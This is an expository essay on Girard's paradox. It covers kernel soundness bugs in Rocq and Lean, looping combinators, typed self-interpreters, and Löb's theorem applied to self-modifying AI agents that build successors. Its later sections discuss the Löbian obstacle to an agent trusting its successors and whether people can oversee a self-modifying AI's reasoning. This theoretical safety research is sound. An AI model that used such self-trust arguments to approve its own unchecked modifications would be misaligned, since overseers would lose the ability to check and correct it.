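A bug in the proof assistant Rocq disabled its defence against Girard's paradox. Rocq allows users to switch off the universe check within a module, a named block of definitions, and the check should resume when the module ends. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-72714 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of security flaws, one part of the kernel kept its own copy of this setting, which stayed off. Rocq then reported that the check was on while it accepted definitions with inconsistent levels, so it also accepted Hurkens's proof. Rocq's command for listing the axioms behind a theorem listed none, so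 even an audit of the proof would have found nothing wrong.

The flaw is now fixed. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Universe Checking State Desynchronised After Module Close* lists 9.2.0 as the last affected version. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72714 rocq* (2026), the Linux distribution Fedora closed its report on 6 October 2026 and named its Rocq 9.3.0 packages as the fix. Two other databases are out of date. NVD's statement that no fix exists dates from 24 August, and OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72714* (2026) still listed no fixed version on 21 November.

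Rocq's universe check had failed before. Rocq's bug list, which covers versions up to 8.20, has seven fixed bugs under "universes" alone. In one, the program simplified a level two steps above Set to a level one step above it. Another bug, in the module system, left some constraints out of the files where Rocq stores checked proofs. Enrico Tassi found it by running Rocq's separate checker, coqchk, on a large mathematical library.

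Other flaws in Rocq don't involve universes. Several were in the guard checker, which makes sure that recursive definitions terminate. Without it, a user could define a proof of False as a call to itself. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint* credits Tristan Stérin and Jonathan Brossard with finding one such flaw, in which the checker overlooked some calls between functions defined together. Rocq's changelog lists three other guard checker inconsistencies that version 9.1 fixed in September 2025.

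Lean's kernel has had errors too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple process on whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), traces the error in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* to the kernel's handling of certain data types, for which it did not type-check some arguments. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the false proof to a short proof of False, and Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report. De Moura classes the error as an implementation bug, not a fault in the underlying theory.

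The usual protection against such bugs is to check proofs with a second, independently written kernel. The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker for Lean, but only because of a separate bug in nanoda that its developers had already fixed. An AI-assisted search at OpenAI then found several more mistakes in Lean's official kernel, and nanoda caught all of them.

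Carneiro's lean4lean project aims for a machine-checked proof that a kernel correctly implements Lean's theory. According to de Moura, the project's consistency proof does not yet cover inductive types, such as ℕ and lists, and lean4lean's kernel had the same bug as the official one. De Moura expects that completing this part of the proof would have exposed the bug.

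## What does the paradox show about programs and agents that reason about themselves?

In type theory a proof is also a program, so one can run the proof of False. It never finishes, because the proof has no normal form. A program that only runs forever has little use, but in the 1980s computer scientists asked whether the proof also contained a general method of recursion, which lets a program call itself as often as it needs to.

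### From a contradiction to a loop

In *'Type' Is Not a Type* (1986), Meyer and Reinhold claimed that Girard's proof yields a fixed-point combinator Y, which takes any function f from a type to itself and satisfies Y f = f (Y f). Unfolding this equation gives f (f (f ...)), with no limit on the number of calls to f.

Fixed points disturb ordinary reasoning about programs. Meyer and Reinhold's example has a successor function suc and an operation cond with two laws:

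cond x x y z = y

cond x (suc x) y z = z

The laws cause no contradiction as long as nothing equals its own successor. But a = Y suc satisfies a = suc a, so cond a a y z equals both y and z. Any two elements are then equal, so 1 = 0.

Reinhold later called the announcement "premature". Shortly before the presentation, Reinhold noticed that the construction used features that λ∗ lacks, and could not prove that it gave a fixed-point combinator even with them. Howe (1987), in *The Computational Behaviour of Girard's Paradox*, then built a formal proof of the paradox with the proof assistant Nuprl and showed that the resulting term gives something weaker, a looping combinator. This is a family of terms L₀, L₁, ... in which Lₙ f equals f (Lₙ₊₁ f). Each step applies f once more, as with Y, but uses the next term in the family instead of repeating the same one.

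Reinhold's thesis traces the loop to two lemmas, whose proofs keep returning to the front in turn as a computer evaluates the proof of False. Reinhold replaced False with the type ΠA:Type. (A → A) → A and inserted a call to f into one of the lemmas, so that each round of the loop calls f. The program called f at least 69 times in 970,000 steps before it ran out of memory. Howe used the same method and proved that the loop continues forever.

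Both analyses started from one particular proof. Coquand and Herbelin (1994), in *A-translation and looping combinators in pure type systems*, showed that one can start from any proof of False in U, U⁻ and similar systems. They fix an arbitrary proposition A and proceed as follows.

1. Replace every proposition B in the proof by (B → A) → A. This turns the proof of False into a proof of A in which every function, once it has all its arguments, returns a proof of A.
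2. Since A is a variable, a proof of A cannot start with λ, and no assumption proves A directly. The proof must therefore be a function applied to all its arguments. Carrying out the application gives another proof of A with the same form, so the computation never stops.
3. Insert a call to f : A → A at the start of every function body. Each application now produces one more f.

This gives a looping combinator in U⁻, and replacing all the sorts by Type turns it into one in λ∗.

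### Why type checking becomes undecidable

In λ∗ types can contain programs, so a loop in a program can make the type checker run forever. Let P be a family of types indexed by numbers, let t be a program that computes a number, and let x be a variable of type P t. If t computes to 0, then x also has type P 0, so to check whether x has type P 0, a type checker has to determine whether t computes to 0. With a looping combinator, t can be any program, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether its output is 0. Coquand and Herbelin conclude that type checking under Type:Type is undecidable.

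Reinhold had reached this result in 1989 with a more cautious argument. A looping combinator runs forever when evaluated in one order, but Reinhold could not rule out that it would stop in another. The argument therefore uses only functions that always return a value, all of which λ∗ can express. If an algorithm could decide which results λ∗ programs compute, its running time would limit the difficulty of every decidable problem, and the time hierarchy theorem shows that no such limit exists.

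The result also means that it isn't enough for a compiler to stop when it finds explicit recursion during type checking. Reinhold points out that this check would miss looping combinators, which consist only of ordinary functions.

Proofs in System U can loop too, and no algorithm can decide whether two of them compute to the same result. Type checking is still decidable, because the domains and propositions that the checker computes with never contain proofs, so it never encounters these loops.

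### Is there a true fixed-point combinator?

Nobody knows whether λ∗ or U also contains a fixed-point combinator. In 2025, Geuvers and Verkoelen ruled out the best-known candidates in U. They showed that Curry's combinator Y and Turing's combinator Θ are not typable in U, meaning that one cannot add types to them and obtain a legal proof. They also showed that Ω = (λx. x x)(λx. x x), which computes to itself, is not typable in U, which confirms a conjecture that Coquand and Herbelin had made for U⁻.

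All three terms apply a function containing a self-application, x x, to an argument containing another, y y. Geuvers and Verkoelen show that x x is typable only if x's type has a certain form, and that a function containing y y never has a type of that form.

The looping combinator from Hurkens's proof avoids this pattern. With its types erased, it is

L = λf. (λx. x (λp. λq. f (q p q)) x) (λy. y y)

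To see how it works, write G for λp. λq. f (q p q) and D for λy. y y. Then

L f = D G D = G G D = f (D G D)

so L f = f (L f), and L is a true fixed-point combinator. With the types in place, the copy of D G D inside f carries different types from the original, so the typed terms form only a looping combinator. The same happens in Coquand's 2023 variation, whose proof of False also computes to itself only after one erases types.

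### Programming with Type:Type

A programming language doesn't need every program to terminate, so Type:Type is less of a problem for it than for a logic. *A Polymorphic λ-calculus with Type:Type* (Cardelli, 1986) presents such a language, with an explicit operator μ for recursion. For any type A, the program μx:A. x has type A and calls itself forever. So every type has a member even without Girard's argument, including ∀A. A, which corresponds to False. Cardelli argues that the language is inconsistent as a logic but not as a system of computation. Geuvers and Verkoelen likewise find λ∗ and U interesting as systems of computation, since not all of their terms are equal.

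In return, programs can compute with types as they do with numbers. In Cardelli's language, the arrow in A → B is a function of type Type → Type → Type. Cardelli expected this to help with linking program modules and writing database programs that take the layout of the data as an argument.

With Type:Type, type checking may not terminate. Cardelli accepted this and proposed partial type checkers, where more complex checkers would recognise more of the correct programs. A program that passes can still run without further type checks. According to Reinhold, a language with dependent types and recursion has undecidable type checking even without Type:Type. Meyer and Reinhold's problem with cond also arises in any language where one can define a = suc a by recursion. Type:Type therefore adds little to the problems that the designers of such a language have already accepted.

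### Programs that interpret their own language

A self-interpreter is an interpreter for a language, written in that language. JavaScript and Python have them. In a typed language, the representation of a program should ideally record the program's type. Let Exp A be the type of representations of programs of type A. For each type A, a typed self-interpreter has a function from Exp A to A that turns a representation back into the program.

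Such interpreters seemed to require an endless series of larger languages. In 1991 Frank Pfenning and Peter Lee could represent System F only in a larger system, Fω, which adds functions from types to types. To represent Fω, they needed to quantify over domains, which Fω does not allow. Other researchers conjectured in 2009 that the next language would need a still higher form of quantification.

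*Self-Representation in Girard's System U* (Brown and Palsberg, 2015) showed that the series stops at System U. According to its abstract, quoted in *[Link] Self-Representation in Girard's System U*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, types that depend on domains are enough to stop it. The rule (△,□) permits such types and also makes U⁻ inconsistent. Brown and Palsberg wrote three programs, each of which can process a representation of itself: a self-interpreter, a test of a program's structure, and a translation into another style of programming.

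A classical argument seems to support the suspicion that U can represent itself only because it is inconsistent. Suppose a computable function u always returns a value, and u(x, y) is the result of running the program with code x on input y whenever that program always terminates. Let p(x) = u(x, x) + 1. Then p always terminates, so it has a code c, and p(c) = u(c, c) + 1 = p(c) + 1, which is impossible. Many researchers concluded that a language in which all programs terminate cannot interpret itself.

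In *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier*, Brown and Palsberg (2016) refuted the claim that a language in which all programs terminate cannot have a self-interpreter. They wrote one for Fω, which is such a language. The classical argument for the claim runs a program on its own representation. In Fω this step may have no type, because the program may not accept that representation as input. Fω has the same three rules as higher-order logic and is consistent, so a language can represent itself without being inconsistent.

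How much this achieves depends on what counts as a self-interpreter. Andrej Bauer's *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T* (2016) showed that almost any terminating language with numbers and pairs meets Brown and Palsberg's conditions, including System T, a small language of functions on numbers. Bauer called this an abuse of their definition and asked for a better one, since their own interpreter has a structure that the System T example lacks. Verkleij's *A Study In Meta* (2021) suggests requiring that one can define functions on representations by following the structure of the represented program.

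In *Typed Self-Evaluation via Intensional Type Functions*, Brown and Palsberg (2017) distinguish two kinds of self-interpreter. A self-recognizer only recovers a program from its representation, while a self-evaluator runs the program and returns a representation of the result. Their interpreter for Fω is a self-recognizer.

Ding and Zhang (2024), in *The Normalization Barrier Revisited*, consider a self-evaluator that does its own type checking, as the interpreters of practical languages do. It takes the code of any program, well-typed or not, and returns either the code of the program's normal form or an error value. They also assume a function that combines the codes of a program and an input into the code of the program applied to that input. All codes now have the same type, so the type checker no longer blocks the classical argument. Let p take a code x and return a function that ignores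 its argument and returns the result of evaluating x applied to x. Applying p to its own code gives a function whose normal form has to contain the code of that same normal form. This cannot happen in a standard numbering, because the code of a term is larger than any number written inside the term. Fω therefore has no interpreter of this kind. Ding and Zhang stress that this does not contradict the 2016 result, which concerns a different kind of interpreter.

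Bauer proved a similar impossibility result for System T: no program in it can compute the code of a term's normal form from the term's own code. Greg Brown (2024), in *A Fuelled Self-Reducer for System T via Primrose*, gets around this by giving the program an extra number that limits how many steps it may take. The program works whenever this limit is high enough, but Bauer's theorem implies that no System T program can calculate such a limit from the term's code. The impossibility result also depends on the encoding. If the code of a term is simply the code of its normal form, the function that returns its input unchanged computes the normal form's code.

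A typed self-interpreter includes a function from Exp ⊥ to ⊥. This looks like a proof within the language of its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem might seem to rule out. Dan Doel raised this point in a comment under Bauer's post and suggested that the theorem doesn't apply because the representations are divided by type.

### Löb's theorem and agents that build successors

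The limits on self-trust are stricter when a theory can express "this theory proves φ" for every sentence φ. We write this as Prov φ. *Löb's theorem*, published by Martin Löb in 1955, says that if a theory proves Prov φ → φ, then it proves φ. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists what the theorem needs:

- If the theory proves φ, it proves Prov φ.
- The theory proves Prov (φ → χ) → (Prov φ → Prov χ).
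- The theory proves Prov φ → Prov (Prov φ).
- The theory has reflective sentences, which refer to their own provability.

The proof takes a reflective sentence ψ that is equivalent to Prov ψ → φ.

1. ψ implies Prov ψ → φ. By the first two conditions, Prov ψ therefore implies Prov (Prov ψ) → Prov φ.
2. By the third condition, Prov ψ also implies Prov (Prov ψ). Hence Prov ψ implies Prov φ.
3. Suppose the theory proves Prov φ → φ. Then Prov ψ implies φ. This is what ψ says, so the theory proves ψ.
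4. By the first condition, the theory proves Prov ψ, and so by step 3 it proves φ.

If φ is False, this is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, applied Löb's theorem to AI systems that rewrite themselves or build other systems. Suppose an agent acts only after proving in a theory T that the action is safe, and it is deciding whether to build a successor that works the same way. It cannot check all the successor's future actions in advance, so it must argue in general that the successor will act only if T proves the action safe, and that whatever T proves safe is safe. The second claim has the form Prov φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, if T proved this for every action, it would also prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

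The paper focuses on proof because a long series of self-modifications would probably end badly if each carried its own independent chance of disaster. Proofs from true axioms carry no such risk. The paper gives technical ways around the obstacle but leaves the problem open for agents that reason with probabilities. It also acknowledges that its model is far from how a realistic AI would work. One commenter objected that there are so many possible models of a self-improving AI that work on any single one is unlikely to matter. The reply was that a precise model at least makes its own limits clear, which gives later work a starting point.

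Later work has applied Löb's theorem to other kinds of reasoner. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they include reflective sentences. Some of these logics include the principle that whatever an agent knows is true. This is Prov φ → φ with "knows" in place of "proves", so Löb's theorem makes every sentence provable. The paper offers two weaker logics that avoid the problem. *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) considers rules for deciding which claims to endorse. When the rules can establish that a claim would be correct if endorsed, they lead to its endorsement. An attacker could exploit this with a harmful claim that comes true only once someone endorses it. The argument applies only to rules that satisfy Löb's conditions, and an informal editorial policy may not satisfy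 them.

### Type theory as a language for such agents

*Strongly-normalising agents* (Bak 2015), a short unfinished draft, uses type theory to respond to the Löbian obstacle. Bak's agents reason in a dependently typed language in which every program terminates, so the language is consistent and type checking is decidable. An agent knows a proposition only if it has a proof of it, and each successor keeps all its predecessor's proofs. An agent can also check a proof it receives from another agent and add it to its own.

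Checking proofs one at a time avoids Löb's theorem, because the agent never has to assume that everything provable is true. But the agent in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's problem has to approve a successor before the successor has found any proofs to check. Bak turns next to agents that reflect on their own values, which he represents as a function from terms of the language to numbers. This part of the draft contains only a note to explain the Type:Type problem and introduce universe hierarchies. The problem would plausibly arise here, since a function that accepts terms of every type seems to need a type that covers them all. Bak does not work this out or connect Girard's paradox to Löb's theorem.

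In the thread *[Link] Self-Representation in Girard's System U*, the poster thought that System U could be a powerful language for AI programs that optimise themselves. Another commenter replied that the result was useful for programming languages but not for logic. For a program to verify its own modifications, its language would need a part in which all proofs terminate, and System U does not provide one. The poster answered that people can control a self-modifying AI only if they understand how it reasons about its own code, and that a strong type system might make this possible.

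The critic is right that proving a modified program safe in U is no evidence that it is safe, since every proposition has a proof in U. But type checking in U still has some value, because it can guarantee, for example, that a program transformation turns well-typed programs into well-typed programs. The critic also remarked that a self-interpreting version of Martin-Löf's type theory would have been astounding. The 2016 interpreter for Fω is a partial step towards one, since Fω is consistent. But Fω has no dependent types, so propositions about its own programs can't be expressed in it as they can in Martin-Löf's theory.

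### Universe levels and chains of trust

An agent can get around the Löbian obstacle by building a successor with a weaker theory that the agent's own theory proves sound. The successor must then use a still weaker theory for its own successor, and so on. This resembles a universe hierarchy, in which each universe contains the one below it. Both use levels to avoid circularity, either a type that contains itself or a theory that proves its own soundness. The resemblance has some mathematical basis, because a universe corresponds roughly to an inaccessible cardinal, and ZFC with n + 1 inaccessible cardinals proves that ZFC with n of them is consistent.

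However, a mathematician who needs a larger universe can always move up to another one, whereas the agents move down their hierarchy. If the first agent starts at level n and each successor must be at least one level lower, the chain ends after at most n successors. Numbered levels therefore cannot provide what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff ask for, which is a chain that never ends and in which the trusted mathematics never falls below a fixed theory.

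Löb's theorem and Girard's paradox also have different premises. Girard's paradox depends on which types a theory allows, and it requires neither a provability predicate nor self-referential sentences. Löb's theorem requires both, but it applies even to first-order arithmetic, which has no universes. Girard's paradox shows that certain theories are inconsistent, whereas Löb's theorem limits what a consistent theory can prove about itself.

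Solving one problem therefore doesn't solve the other. Rocq and Lean, for example, have universe levels but are still subject to Gödel's theorem. Conversely, a method that let an agent trust its successors would not make Type:Type safe. An agent that reasoned in type theory would need both a restriction such as universe levels, to keep its logic consistent, and a separate solution to the Löbian obstacle.
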